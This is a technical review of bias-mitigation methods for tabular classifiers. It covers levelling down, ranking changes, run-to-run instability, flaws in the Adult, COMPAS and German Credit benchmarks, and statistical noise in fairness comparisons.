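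Some of the gains went to unqualified people. The unprivileged group's false positive rate also rose significantly in 61% of cases. Chen and colleagues count this as a benefit because the positive label is the favourable one in their tasks, but a borrower who gets a loan they can't repay may be worse off.

The contrast with image classifiers fits Zietlow and colleagues' explanation. The models trained on tabular data still misclassified 9% of their training data, so the methods had errors to correct. Each group's rates also moved in the same direction on training and test data. But the two studies used different methods and parity conditions, so the kind of data may not be the only cause of the contrast.

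Chen and colleagues tested whether the privileged group's losses were necessary by applying MirrorFair only to the unprivileged group and keeping the original decisions for everyone else. Compared with ordinary MirrorFair, the unprivileged group's selection rate was statistically the same in 31 of 32 tasks, the privileged group's was higher in 19, and accuracy was the same in 28. The overall selection rate was one point higher. Much of the loss was avoidable, but the demographic parity gap was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in one, so the ordinary version would score better on the usual measure. The modified version has the same practical and legal limits as group thresholds, because it uses each person's group.

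When Chen and colleagues closed the gap by lowering the unprivileged group's threshold until its selection rate matched the privileged group's, accuracy was worse than MirrorFair's in 24 of the 32 tasks.

Equal rates can also hide a large change in how many people a classifier accepts. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, applied seven methods to neural networks at default settings. Some of their results on Adult, where 23.9% of people truly have high incomes, show the problem:

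| Method | Selection rate | Gap between men and women | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 26.0 points | 80.6% |
| Learned fair representations | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 76.6% |
| Group thresholds | 16.7% | 0.5 points | 79.3% |
| Reject option classification | 39.3% | 5.5 points | 72.8% |

Learned fair representations closed the gap by rejecting almost everybody, so levelling down for both groups can happen on tabular data too. Group thresholds reached the same gap while accepting far more people, but still fewer than the original network. Since about a third of the people in the Adult dataset are women, the original network must have selected roughly 7% of women and 33% of men, and the thresholds moved both rates to about 17%. More than three men lost a positive decision for every woman who gained one.

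### Reordering within groups

Setting a different threshold for a group changes how many of its members the classifier accepts but keeps them in the same order. Methods that retrain the model produce new scores, so one woman may overtake another. Goethals and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of people:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

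It is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. A tau of 0.78 means that 11% of pairs changed places. These are the values within each group, compared with the original network:

| Method | Adult, women | Adult, men | COMPAS, Black defendants | COMPAS, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned fair representations | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
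| Adversarial debiasing | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Meta-algorithm | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

On the Adult dataset, learned fair representations put the members of each group in an essentially random order. The other methods changed the order less, and part of that change would probably have occurred anyway, because retraining an ordinary network also reorders people. On the law school data, the meta-algorithm reversed the order almost completely. An inverted label seems a likelier cause than the randomness Goethals and colleagues see in this result, because the meta-algorithm's area under the ROC curve was 0.12, and flipping its scores would make that 0.88, the same as the original network's.

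Post-processing doesn't change the scores, so its tau is always 1. This can be misleading, because equalized odds post-processing that flips decisions at random may reject someone with a high score and accept someone from the same group with a low one.

Reordering people within a group can improve predictions. Adversarial debiasing raised the area under the curve on the Adult dataset from 0.81 to 0.83 for women and from 0.83 to 0.84 for men. Reordering can also be justified when the recorded labels are biased within a group. But Goethals and colleagues prove that separate thresholds can recover the best fair decisions if the bias preserves everyone's order within their group. For example, if bias lowers every woman's score by 10%, a threshold of 0.45 for women and 0.5 for men corrects for it.

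Separate thresholds can't correct bias that changes the ranking within a group. For example, the biased exam labels described earlier were harsher on boys who studied little than on other boys, and a separate threshold for boys can't fix that difference. Without such bias, Goethals and colleagues recommend retraining methods only if they improve the ranking within groups, or if the law or missing data rules out separate thresholds.

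### Equal scores, different people

Two methods with the same accuracy and the same gap may also change decisions for different people. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, tuned several methods to similar accuracy and parity on five datasets. On each dataset, of the people whose decision was changed by at least one method, fewer than 9% had it changed by all of them.

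This measure is strict because one method that changes very few decisions lowers it. On the credit data, reject option classification changed 0.4% of decisions and exponentiated gradient changed 18.4%, so the overlap could hardly have exceeded 2%, regardless of whose decisions each method changed. On Adult, the same calculation allows an overlap of about 45%, so the low figure there reflects real disagreement.

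Krco and colleagues also ran each method ten times. These are the results for demographic parity on Adult:

| Method | Decisions changed in an average run | Decisions changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Reject option classification | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Learned fair representations | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 18.9% | 0.1% |

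Setting a separate threshold for each group changed the fewest decisions, and nearly always the same ones. Much of exponentiated gradient's instability probably comes from its random choice between models, but on COMPAS it changed the decisions for almost the same people every time.

Models can agree less with one another after a fairness constraint is applied, even though the constraint rules out some models. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained random forests to predict student performance, changing only the random seed, and the forests mostly agreed. After they applied a fairness method to each forest, the models still had similar accuracy and parity, but for 20% of the students the prediction was comparable to a coin flip.

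Long and colleagues explain this with a one-feature example. The most accurate threshold is 0, but its average gap in error rates is 0.15. If the gap may be at most 0.10, the best choices are two thresholds, one on each side of 0, with equal accuracy and equal gaps. People between them are accepted under one and rejected under the other, and neither accuracy nor the gap gives a reason to choose one over the other.

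In principle, the disagreement can affect everyone. Ten models could each be wrong about a different tenth of the population, with each model's errors spread evenly over the groups. Every model would then have an accuracy of 0.9 and no gap in accuracy, but each person would get a wrong decision from exactly one of them. Long and colleagues propose averaging the scores of several models, and prove that the probability of disagreement between such averages falls exponentially as the number of models grows.

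Some researchers want to remove this variation because it makes a person's outcome depend on a random seed. Others see it as an opportunity, because a developer with many equally accurate models can choose among them for another quality, such as being easier to interpret.

### Figures a comparison should publish

Reporting each group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate before and after the intervention would show whether a method levels down. Studies already calculate these rates to obtain the gap, so publishing them takes little extra work. Zietlow and colleagues also recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-off group. They prefer it to that group's true positive rate, which a classifier can raise simply by accepting more people. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) checks whether any group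 does worse than it would under the unconstrained model.

Rates don't identify the people affected, so a comparison should also count the changed decisions, by group and direction, and report how many of those changes recur when the method runs again. Krco and colleagues' checklist includes these counts, the subgroups whose decisions change most, and the subgroups where a gap remains.

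## How much do the benchmark datasets shape the results?

Most comparisons rest on a few datasets, and publishing each group's rates helps only if those data are sound. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveys 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and identifies 226 datasets, more than 100 of which were used in only one article each. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35.

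| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row | a respondent to a US household survey | a defendant in Broward County, Florida | a person who received a loan from a bank in southern Germany |
| Period | March 1994 | 2013–2014 | 1973–1975 |
| Label to predict | income above $50,000 | new arrest within two years | every instalment paid on time |
| Rows | 48,842 | about 6,200 in the usual version | 1,000 |

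All three datasets come from real human processes, record sensitive attributes and have base rates that differ between groups. Influential early papers used them, which gave later researchers a reason to use them too, so they could compare new methods with earlier results. Elzayn and Goldin's 2026 experiments still included all three.

### Adult

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted the Adult dataset from US Census Bureau data and donated it to the UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1996. The underlying survey is good, with trained interviewers and a sample designed to represent the US population. The prediction task is less convincing, since few people need to guess from someone's job and schooling whether they earn more than $50,000. Respondents also tend to under-report their income, and about 7% of the rows have missing values.

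In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) showed that Adult's $50,000 income threshold affects the results. Adult's documentation didn't identify the census file it came from, so they matched its rows against a 1994 supplement to the Current Population Survey. This gave them a slightly larger copy of Adult, with 49,531 rows and each person's income in dollars.

Adult is an odd dataset on which to study unequal accuracy. Models often perform worse on historically disadvantaged groups, but on Adult an ordinary logistic regression was right for 92.7% of women and 91.4% of Black people, compared with 85% of everyone. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In 1994, when the median income was $26,000, an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, so a model that predicted a low income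 for every woman would be right about 89% of the time.

Ding and colleagues trained gradient boosting models to predict whether people earned more than a threshold, which they varied from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each threshold, they applied three fairness methods, which were learned fair representations, exponentiated gradient and group-specific decision thresholds. Reaching demographic parity or equal opportunity lowered accuracy much more when the income threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. A likely reason is that base rates can differ more between groups in the middle of the income distribution than near the top, where few people in any group earn more than the threshold.

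When exponentiated gradient enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity violation also rose steadily with the income threshold. At the highest thresholds, so few people had positive labels that the confidence intervals for equal opportunity were too wide to compare methods.

Results on Adult show the accuracy lost by enforcing parity at only one, unusual income threshold, $50,000, and in many cases they understate the loss at other thresholds. The experiment is weaker evidence about how the three methods compare, because Ding and colleagues tuned one of them, learned fair representations, at $50,000 and kept those settings at every other threshold.

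### COMPAS

ProPublica assembled the COMPAS data for its 2016 investigation. It took criminal records from the county clerk's website, jail records and risk scores from the sheriff's office, and prison records from the state, then matched the records by name and date of birth, which produces some errors. According to Northpointe, the data also lack several risk factors that its tool uses.

The label is the more serious problem. It records whether the police arrested someone again, while the decision maker wants to know whether the person committed another crime. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, the gap between rearrest and reoffending can differ by race. Criminal history, the main predictor, has the same weakness. A method that equalises true positive rates on these data equalises them among people who were rearrested, but the rates may still be unequal among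 people who reoffended. Unlike the pupils' exam results, these labels cannot be checked against a second set.

Bao and colleagues set out these objections in 2021, and *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises them as biased labels, measurement error that nobody can correct without a reliable ground truth, poor recording of race, racial bias in the other features, and selection in who has a label. For example, the data treat "Hispanic" as a race, although the US census treats it as an ethnicity. Bao and colleagues advised researchers to stop using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods, partly because technical results could enter the debate on criminal justice without the context they need. *Beyond Incompatibility* accepts the objections but still reports COMPAS results because it improves on a method previously presented on COMPAS. Many other papers are probably in the same position.

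*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also describes a processing mistake in the files. ProPublica wanted to follow everyone for two years, so it dropped people without a new arrest if their screening was too recent, but it didn't apply the same cut-off to people with a new arrest.

ProPublica's rule for removing defendants with less than two years of records raises the reoffending rate, because it keeps those who have already reoffended. Suppose 1,000 defendants have two full years of records and 400 of them reoffend, while another 1,000 were screened later and 200 of them reoffend before the records end. The rule removes the other 800 in the second group, so the rate rises from 40% in the first group to 50% in the dataset (600 of 1,200). The reoffending rates of 51% and 39% in Chouldechova's data come from ProPublica's files, so they are probably too high. Her identity holds at any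 base rates, but the minimum loss of accuracy under demographic parity depends directly on them.

### German Credit

German Credit is small, old and unrepresentative by design. It covers only people who received a loan, leaving out the applicants the bank had already turned down. It also heavily oversamples bad loans, to reach 300 bad and 700 good. The base rate is therefore an artefact of the sampling, as is any accuracy figure that depends on it.

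For fairness research, the worst fault in the German Credit data is in the variable that combines sex and marital status. The original code table at the UCI Machine Learning Repository gives one code to women who are divorced, separated or married and another to single men, and researchers used these codes to sort borrowers by sex. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a corrected table. The repository's *South German Credit* (2019) explains that single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover the sex of borrowers with that code.

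The groups labeled "men" and "women" in German Credit don't correspond to actual men and women, so closing the gap between them is not the same as closing the gap between the sexes. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, found that 10 of 22 papers using the dataset reported extracting sex from it. Some of those papers predate the correction to the dataset's codes, but the practice continued afterward. Hirzel and Feffer (2023), in *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification*, supply ready-made settings for German Credit that list three of the old "male" codes as the privileged group. Results that use age as the sensitive attribute don't have this problem, because the data give age in years.

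Other coding errors did less harm. The original documentation reversed the foreign-worker codes, which implied that fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German. Swapping the labels doesn't change a learning algorithm's predictions, so the error matters only to someone interpreting the model.

### The census tasks offered as a replacement

Ding and colleagues offered five new tasks in place of Adult, the ones that Cruz and Hardt later used. The data come from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million US households a year and which recipients must answer by law. These are the 2018 versions:

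| Predict whether a person | People | Accuracy of giving everyone the commoner label | Accuracy of gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| has an income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| has public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| lives at the same address as a year ago | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| has a job | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| commutes for more than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

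Some tasks cover only part of the population to make prediction harder or more meaningful. The address task, for example, includes only people aged 18 to 35, because over 90% of the general population keeps the same address in a given year. The folktables software offers each task for 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, or 255 datasets per task.

Ding and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model on the income task in each state and applied three fairness methods for demographic parity. Setting a separate decision threshold for each group lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by close to five in others. Learned fair representations reduced the demographic parity gap by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. The conclusions of a study that used only one state's data could therefore depend on which state it used.

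When models were trained in one state and tested in another, accuracy and the demographic parity gap could move in either direction, and thresholds that achieved parity in the training state often failed to do so in the test state. Changing the year had less effect than changing the state. A model trained on 2014 data was slightly less accurate on 2018 data, and its parity gap stayed nearly constant, with or without a fairness method.

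Training a separate model and setting separate thresholds in each state gave a national accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 79.2% for a single national model with national thresholds. Both approaches had a racial gap of less than one percentage point. The state models were also about a point more accurate before any correction, so parity lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points in both cases.

The new tasks also have limits. All the data are American. The five tasks draw on one survey, so a method that performs best on all five has not passed five independent tests. The labels describe people's circumstances, not decisions by lenders, judges or employers. Ding and colleagues kept the $50,000 line for the income task so that it could directly replace Adult, although they supply other cut-offs. Because incomes rose, the share of people above that line grew from about 24% in 1994 to about 37% in 2018.

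The shift complicates one of their comparisons. The gap in true positive rates between white and Black people was 11.5 points in the reconstructed Adult data and 14.8 points in the 2018 data, which has over 30 times as many rows. They take this as evidence that larger and newer datasets don't necessarily reduce disparities. The comparison does show that more rows alone don't guarantee a smaller gap, but the income cutoff also fell at a different point in the income distribution in 2018.

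### Datasets with too little to correct

A dataset can test a fairness method only if an ordinary model trained on it violates parity. Before comparing methods, Han and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on each dataset ten times, with different splits and random seeds, and measured the gaps. These are the demographic parity gaps on the ten tabular datasets, in percentage points, with the standard deviation over the ten runs:

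| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Gap | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | race | 16.8 ± 3.5 | yes |
| Adult | race | 12.2 ± 0.7 | yes |
| Census, income | race | 9.8 ± 0.4 | yes |
| Census, commuting time | race | 9.6 ± 0.7 | yes |
| German Credit | age | 12.2 ± 6.0 | no |
| Bank marketing | age | 10.9 ± 4.3 | no |
| KDD Census (a larger relative of Adult) | race | 1.4 ± 1.2 | no |
| Census, employment | race | 1.4 ± 0.4 | no |
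| Census, public insurance | race | 0.5 ± 0.3 | no |
| Census, change of address | race | 0.1 ± 0.2 | no |

German Credit and the bank data have large gaps on average, but the gaps vary so much between runs that a method could appear to halve one by chance. The last four datasets have almost no gap. On the change-of-address task, the network was 77% accurate, about the same as giving everyone the more common label, which always equalises selection rates.

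The verdicts depend on the parity condition and on how researchers define the groups. On the employment task, the selection rates of men and women differed by 0.6 points, but the equalized odds gap was 10.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A researcher who studies equalized odds could therefore use a dataset that the audit rejects. The insurance task has almost no gap between two racial groups, but Defrance and colleagues found large violations when they checked sex, age and several racial groups. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations are their own and that the right fairness measure depends on the application.

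A dataset can also be too easy. Hirzel and Feffer trained a gradient boosting model on each of their 20 datasets and reached a balanced accuracy of 100% on a couple of them, even with five-fold cross-validation. Such a dataset can't reveal a trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds. Hirzel and Feffer recommend testing a new method on at least 20 datasets, but the number matters less if many of the 20 have no unfairness to correct.

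### One name, several versions

Two papers that name the same dataset may use different versions of it. The full Adult dataset has 48,842 rows, but Friedler and colleagues used 32,561 of them, and Han and colleagues used 45,222, roughly the number left after removing rows with missing values. Each choice is defensible, but results from the three versions aren't strictly comparable.

Differences in data preparation are one reason reported accuracy varies so widely. On Adult, Han and colleagues found that accuracy across five earlier papers ranged from about 0.68 to about 0.85. The lowest figure is worse than the 0.76 obtained by labelling everyone as low-income. On German Credit, two papers reported about 0.69 and a third about 0.78, while calling every loan good would give 0.70. The papers also proposed different methods, so data preparation can't explain the whole range.

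Simson and colleagues examined such choices systematically in a 2024 study of 142 papers, which used 36 tabular datasets in 280 combinations of paper and dataset. Half of the experiments with a prediction task gave too little information to be certain which features the model used. For 16%, it was impossible to reconstruct even what the model predicted. Source code was available for 39% of the 280 combinations.

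COMPAS records six racial categories. Of the 59 papers that explained how they handled race, 38 dropped some groups, 20 merged groups and one kept the data as they were. 53 of the 59 were left with only two groups. Asian and Native American defendants had their own categories only in the paper that kept everything. Dropping small groups makes parity easier to reach and gives the reader no evidence about the people removed.

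None of the 36 datasets includes religion. Three include disability or health conditions, but no experiment used these as the sensitive attribute. The papers date from 2021 or earlier, though practices were similar in a smaller check of papers from 2023, apart from the rapid adoption of the folktables data.

Simson and colleagues tested whether data handling affects conclusions by examining nine papers that used the bank marketing data. The papers differed in which version of the data they used, whether they treated age, job or marital status as sensitive, and how they divided age into two groups. Together, they used seven combinations of these choices. For each combination, the researchers trained 13 ordinary models on ten splits and ranked them, first by F1 score and then by equalized odds gap. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and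 about 0 for unrelated ones.

The average correlation between combinations was 0.75 for F1 score and 0.04 for equalized odds. In one comparison, the second-fairest model under one combination was the second-least fair under another. Fairness rankings were also unstable when the fairness methods from Friedler and colleagues' study replaced the ordinary models.

The figure of 0.04 overstates the effect of what most people would call data preparation, because choosing marital status instead of age changes the question. A model with similar error rates for young and old customers won't necessarily have similar ones for married and single customers. Han and colleagues also found the gaps in the bank data unstable, so some of the variation is probably chance. Even so, a reader who sees only "Bank" in a results table can't tell which of the seven questions a paper answered.

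### A larger corpus

Simson and colleagues created FairGround, the collection behind the 44-dataset comparison, in response to these problems. They documented each dataset's source, sensitive attributes and label, and wrote software that prepares the data the same way every time. Users can change the default choices, but the software makes those choices visible.

The count of 44 datasets treats each version as a separate entry. The census survey supplies ten entries (five tasks in two sizes), the bank data four, German Credit four, COMPAS three and the MEPS medical survey three. These five sources account for 24 of the 44, and the corpus draws on about 22 sources, three of them synthetic. Simson and colleagues report that nearly 60% of the datasets are American. Their table of countries adds up to 47 datasets, but in the list of 44, 25 are American, or 57%. Six datasets come from Portugal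 and four from Germany. Apart from one dataset labelled as worldwide, none covers Africa or Latin America.

Testing on more datasets changes which methods look good. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit alone, three of the seven methods (the disparate impact remover, GerryFair and the post-processing method) never had the smallest violation of demographic parity or equalized odds. Across the whole corpus, all seven had the smallest violation in at least one scenario, partly because a method has more chances to come first in 136 scenarios than in a handful.

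Simson and colleagues also built smaller collections in which the methods behave as differently as possible across scenarios. Their algorithm starts with the scenario whose results correlate least with all the others. It repeatedly adds the scenario whose results correlate least with those already chosen, until adding another would make the average correlation zero or positive. The resulting collection has 22 scenarios from 22 entries and does not include Adult, the most popular dataset in the field.

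Finally, Simson and colleagues asked which properties of a dataset predict how much a method changes the results. For each method, they trained random forests to predict the change in performance and parity relative to the unconstrained logistic regression, using properties of the scenarios such as size, share of missing values, group sizes and base rates. For equalized odds, the most important property on average was how well the other features predict the sensitive attribute. They measured this by training another random forest to predict the attribute and computing its area under the ROC curve.

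How much the features reveal about the group mattered for all the methods, which fits how they work. An ordinary model can treat groups differently when the features reveal the group, so a method has more to correct. Such features also let a method that can't use the group in its decisions correct the gap indirectly, as Zhang and colleagues' rule does.

The difference in base rates mattered for some methods and was negligible for others. Adversarial debiasing depended less on how easily the sensitive attribute could be predicted than on the proportions of binary and integer columns. The reason is unclear. Column types may affect how well the network trains, or they may identify families of related datasets, since ten of them come from one survey.

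Importance scores show which properties the forests relied on, but not whether a higher value makes a method work better or worse. The experiment also reduced every sensitive attribute to two groups, a practice the 2024 study criticised, because some of the seven methods can't handle more. Developers can still use the main finding by measuring how predictable the sensitive attribute is in their own data and giving more weight to benchmark datasets where it is similarly predictable.

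## How much of a measured difference between methods is noise?

Many of the differences that Simson and colleagues measured across FairGround's 136 scenarios were 0.01 or smaller. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size, and in a small test group it can produce a much larger one. Chance affects which people end up in the test set and what a model learns from its training sample. Researchers' choices about settings and evaluation also change the results.

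### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so the rates measured on it differ from the rates in the population. Suppose a classifier accepts about 70% of the truly positive people in both groups, and the test set has 2,000 truly positive people in group A and 50 in group B. The standard error of the gap in true positive rates, meaning its typical distance from the true gap, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.066

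A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, or about ±0.13. A measured gap of 0.10 is therefore compatible with any true gap from −0.03 to 0.23, a range wider than many of the reported differences between methods. Almost all of the error comes from the 50 people in B. Having four times as many people in B would narrow the interval to ±0.07, while having ten times as many in A would leave it at ±0.13.

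Small groups also make the gap look larger than it is, because studies report its absolute value. With these group sizes, a classifier with exactly equal true positive rates would show an average gap of about 0.05. This overestimate is worse for scores that take the largest gap among several groups, or the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, because the largest gap is often the noisiest.

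Two methods tested on the same people share much of this error. If the 50 people in B happen to be easy cases, both methods benefit. The noise in the comparison then depends on how many people the methods decide differently. If two equally good methods disagree on a share d of the n truly positive people in B, the difference between their true positive rates in B has a 95% interval of about

±1.96 × √(d / n)

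With d = 0.1 and n = 50, the interval is ±0.09. Narrowing it to ±0.01 would require about 3,800 truly positive people in B in the test set. Comparing gaps from two papers that used different test sets is even less reliable. With the group sizes above, the interval for the difference between the gaps would be ±0.18.

### Retraining the same model

The training data are a sample too. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, resampled each training set 101 times, trained a model on each version and applied all 101 models to the same test people. For each person they computed the self-consistency, which is the probability that two of the models make the same decision. If B₁ of the B models accept the person and B₀ reject them, it is

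1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

A person's self-consistency is 1 if all the models agree on their prediction and about 0.5 if the models split evenly. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so whether a model predicted rearrest was close to a coin flip.

The gaps between groups also varied from model to model. One forest misclassified 40.5% of non-white defendants and 31.5% of white ones, while another misclassified 35.2% and 42.2%. Their overall error rates were almost the same, 37.4% and 37.6%. A researcher who trained only one forest could have reported a nine-point gap against non-white defendants or a seven-point gap against white ones. Some of this variation is sampling error in the test data, since the three forests with the largest gaps against white defendants all came from the same split.

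Averaged over all the forests, the error rates were 36.9% for non-white and 35.9% for white defendants. Cooper and colleagues found similarly small gaps on most benchmarks and concluded that these benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method.

This conclusion holds for overall error on COMPAS but not for the usual parity conditions. In the published tables, each group's "false positive rate" and "false negative rate" add up to its total error rate, so both are shares of the whole group. The usual rates can be calculated from the same tables. The average forest predicted rearrest for 48.0% of non-white defendants, correctly for 30.0% and wrongly for 18.0%. It missed another 19.0% who were rearrested, so the base rate is 49.0% and the usual false positive rate is 18.0/51.0, or 35%.

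| Average random forest on COMPAS | Non-white | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, share of the whole group | 18.0% | 16.0% | 2.0 |
| False positives, share of those not rearrested | 35% | 26% | 9 |
| False negatives, share of the whole group | 19.0% | 19.9% | 0.9 |
| False negatives, share of those rearrested | 39% | 51% | 12 |
| Selection rate | 48.0% | 35.0% | 13.0 |

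On COMPAS, averaging over many models removed the noise from retraining but left an equalized odds violation of about 12 points and a demographic parity gap of 13, so a fairness method still has something to correct. This doesn't weaken the evidence that a single model gives an unreliable estimate of the gap.

Cooper and colleagues also built a classifier that uses this variation. It combines the 101 models and gives no decision when a person's self-consistency is below 0.75, which happens when 15 or more of the models disagree with the majority. With random forests on COMPAS, it gave no decision for 54% of people. Among the rest, the error rate fell to 23.3% for non-white and 23.9% for white defendants, but the gap in selection rates grew from 13 to 24 points. A second version, in which each of the 101 members combined 51 models, left only about 11% of people undecided and had error rates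 of 32.3% and 30.2%.

German Credit was too small for stable estimates. After Cooper and colleagues removed the borrowers whose sex they could not identify from the data, 690 remained. They trained 1,001,000 random forests on 1,000 splits, and the error rates still varied greatly between splits.

### Untuned models

Friedler and colleagues found that results changed considerably from one random split to the next. Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), in *FairPrep*, inspected the code behind that study and found two problems. The code left the ordinary base models at their default settings and chose the settings of the fairness methods by their scores on the test set.

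Choosing settings on the test set inflates measured accuracy, and the inflation is larger for methods with more settings. Suppose one method has 20 possible settings and another has five, all with a true accuracy of 0.80, and the test set has 200 people. The standard error of each measured accuracy is 0.028. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 0.85 on average and the best of the five about 0.83, so the first method would appear two points better. Real settings often produce similar models, which makes the effect smaller.

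Schelter and colleagues then compared default and tuned base models on German Credit. They combined logistic regression and decision trees with two pre-processing and two post-processing methods and used 16 random seeds, for 1,344 runs in total. In many cases, the tuned models were more accurate and their fairness scores varied less between seeds. They suggested that the variation in the earlier study might come from the lack of tuning.

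Tuning can explain only part of the variation. The test set was 200 people (20% of 1,000), so each group's rates had a large sampling error however well the model was tuned. A model at its default settings adds to the variation if small changes in the training data change it a lot, as they do a decision tree grown without limit.

Small data preparation steps can also decide whether a method seems to work. On the firefighters' exam data, logistic regression was often less than 50% accurate when Schelter and colleagues left the numerical features unscaled, while decision trees were unaffected. But on Adult, filling in missing values instead of deleting incomplete rows had no significant effect on the disparate impact ratio.

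### Choices without a right answer

Repeating an experiment with new random seeds doesn't average out the effects of the researchers' decisions, because those decisions stay the same in every run. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) addresses this with multiverse analysis, a technique from psychology. It repeats an analysis for every combination of reasonable choices and reports the distribution of results instead of a single number.

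Their example is the census task of predicting public health insurance, with race as the sensitive attribute. They listed nine design decisions, such as whether to include race as an input, how to group ages and which of four learning algorithms to use. With two to five options each, these decisions produce 61,440 combinations.

Three more decisions concern only the evaluation of a finished model:

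- whether to compare each racial group separately or the majority with everyone else
- whether to include groups that were left out of the training data
- which people to test on, with seven options such as everyone, Los Angeles only, or everyone except non-citizens

Together they give 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to score the same model.

The equalized odds score of a single model could differ greatly depending on how it is evaluated. For example, suppose the true positive rate is 0.70 for white people, 0.60 for Black people and 0.80 for Asian people, with equal numbers of truly positive Black and Asian people. The gap between the white majority and everyone else combined is zero, but the largest gap between any two of the three groups is 0.20. Simson and colleagues warn that a developer could choose the most flattering evaluation, which they call fairness hacking, by analogy with researchers who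 vary an analysis until it gives a significant result.

A multiverse analysis shows how much the results depend on the researchers' choices, but not which choices are right. The distribution of results also depends on which options the researchers include, so an implausible option can make a stable result look fragile.

### Parity that doesn't carry over to new data

A model can satisfy a parity condition on its training data and violate it on new data, just as it can be less accurate on new data. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on COMPAS with sex as the sensitive attribute, with ordinary training and with three fairness penalties. They compared the demographic parity gap on training and test data for different numbers of training examples.

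The gap was larger on the test data than on the training data with all four kinds of training, especially when there were few training examples. Some penalties made this increase slightly smaller than with ordinary training, while others made it larger, in some cases twice as large. A comparison that reports fairness on the training data therefore favours the methods that overfit most.

Laakom and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the expected increase. In its simplest form, for n training examples, it is

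√( (n/2) × E[ (1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2))² ] × I )

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of training examples in the two groups, E is the average over possible training samples, and I is the mutual information between the trained model and the training examples' features and groups. The more the model depends on the particular people it was trained on, the larger I is.

The sum in the inner brackets limits how much replacing one person can change the measured gap. It is 0.0040 for 1,000 examples split evenly between the two groups and 0.0109 for a 900/100 split, so the limit is 2.7 times as high for the same I. Laakom and colleagues acknowledge that this upper limit can be too loose to be useful for a large network. They also derive versions that are easier to compute.

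### One method in eight evaluations

Narla's 2026 study of group thresholds shows several of these problems. It applied one tool, ThresholdOptimizer from the Fairlearn library, to up to three base models in each of eight evaluations, giving 21 pairs of model and dataset. The thresholds failed to narrow the demographic parity gap in five of the 14 pairs where it started above 0.2, and Narla investigated why.

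Four of the five failures came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test set had 1,235 people, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The census income test set had 20,000 people, including one group of five Alaska Natives and a separate group of 25 that combined American Indians with Alaska Natives. The tool measures the gap between the highest and lowest selection rates, whatever the size of the groups. The table gives the gap before and after applying the thresholds, first for all groups and then for only those with at least 30 people in the test set.

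| Data and model | All groups | Groups of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 0.857 → 0.571 | 0.361 → 0.200 |
| Census income, logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.301 → 0.114 |
| Census income, random forest | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.276 → 0.177 |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 |

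The gaps of 0.571, 0.714 and 0.857 are four, five and six sevenths, as one would expect when comparing a group of seven people with a group of one. If so, the apparent success of gradient boosting on COMPAS, where the gap fell from 0.857 to 0.571, is due to two or three people. Before the thresholds were applied, the same model's equalized odds gap was 1.000 with all groups and 0.296 without the small ones. With the minimum group size, the thresholds narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 pairs.

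The remaining failure was a random forest that predicted pupils' mathematics results. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the data used to train the model, as Fairlearn's documented examples do. The forest had an accuracy of 1.000 on those data, so its scores there gave little indication of its scores for new pupils. The thresholds widened the gap from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla held out a quarter of the training data and chose the thresholds on that quarter, the gap fell to 0.007.

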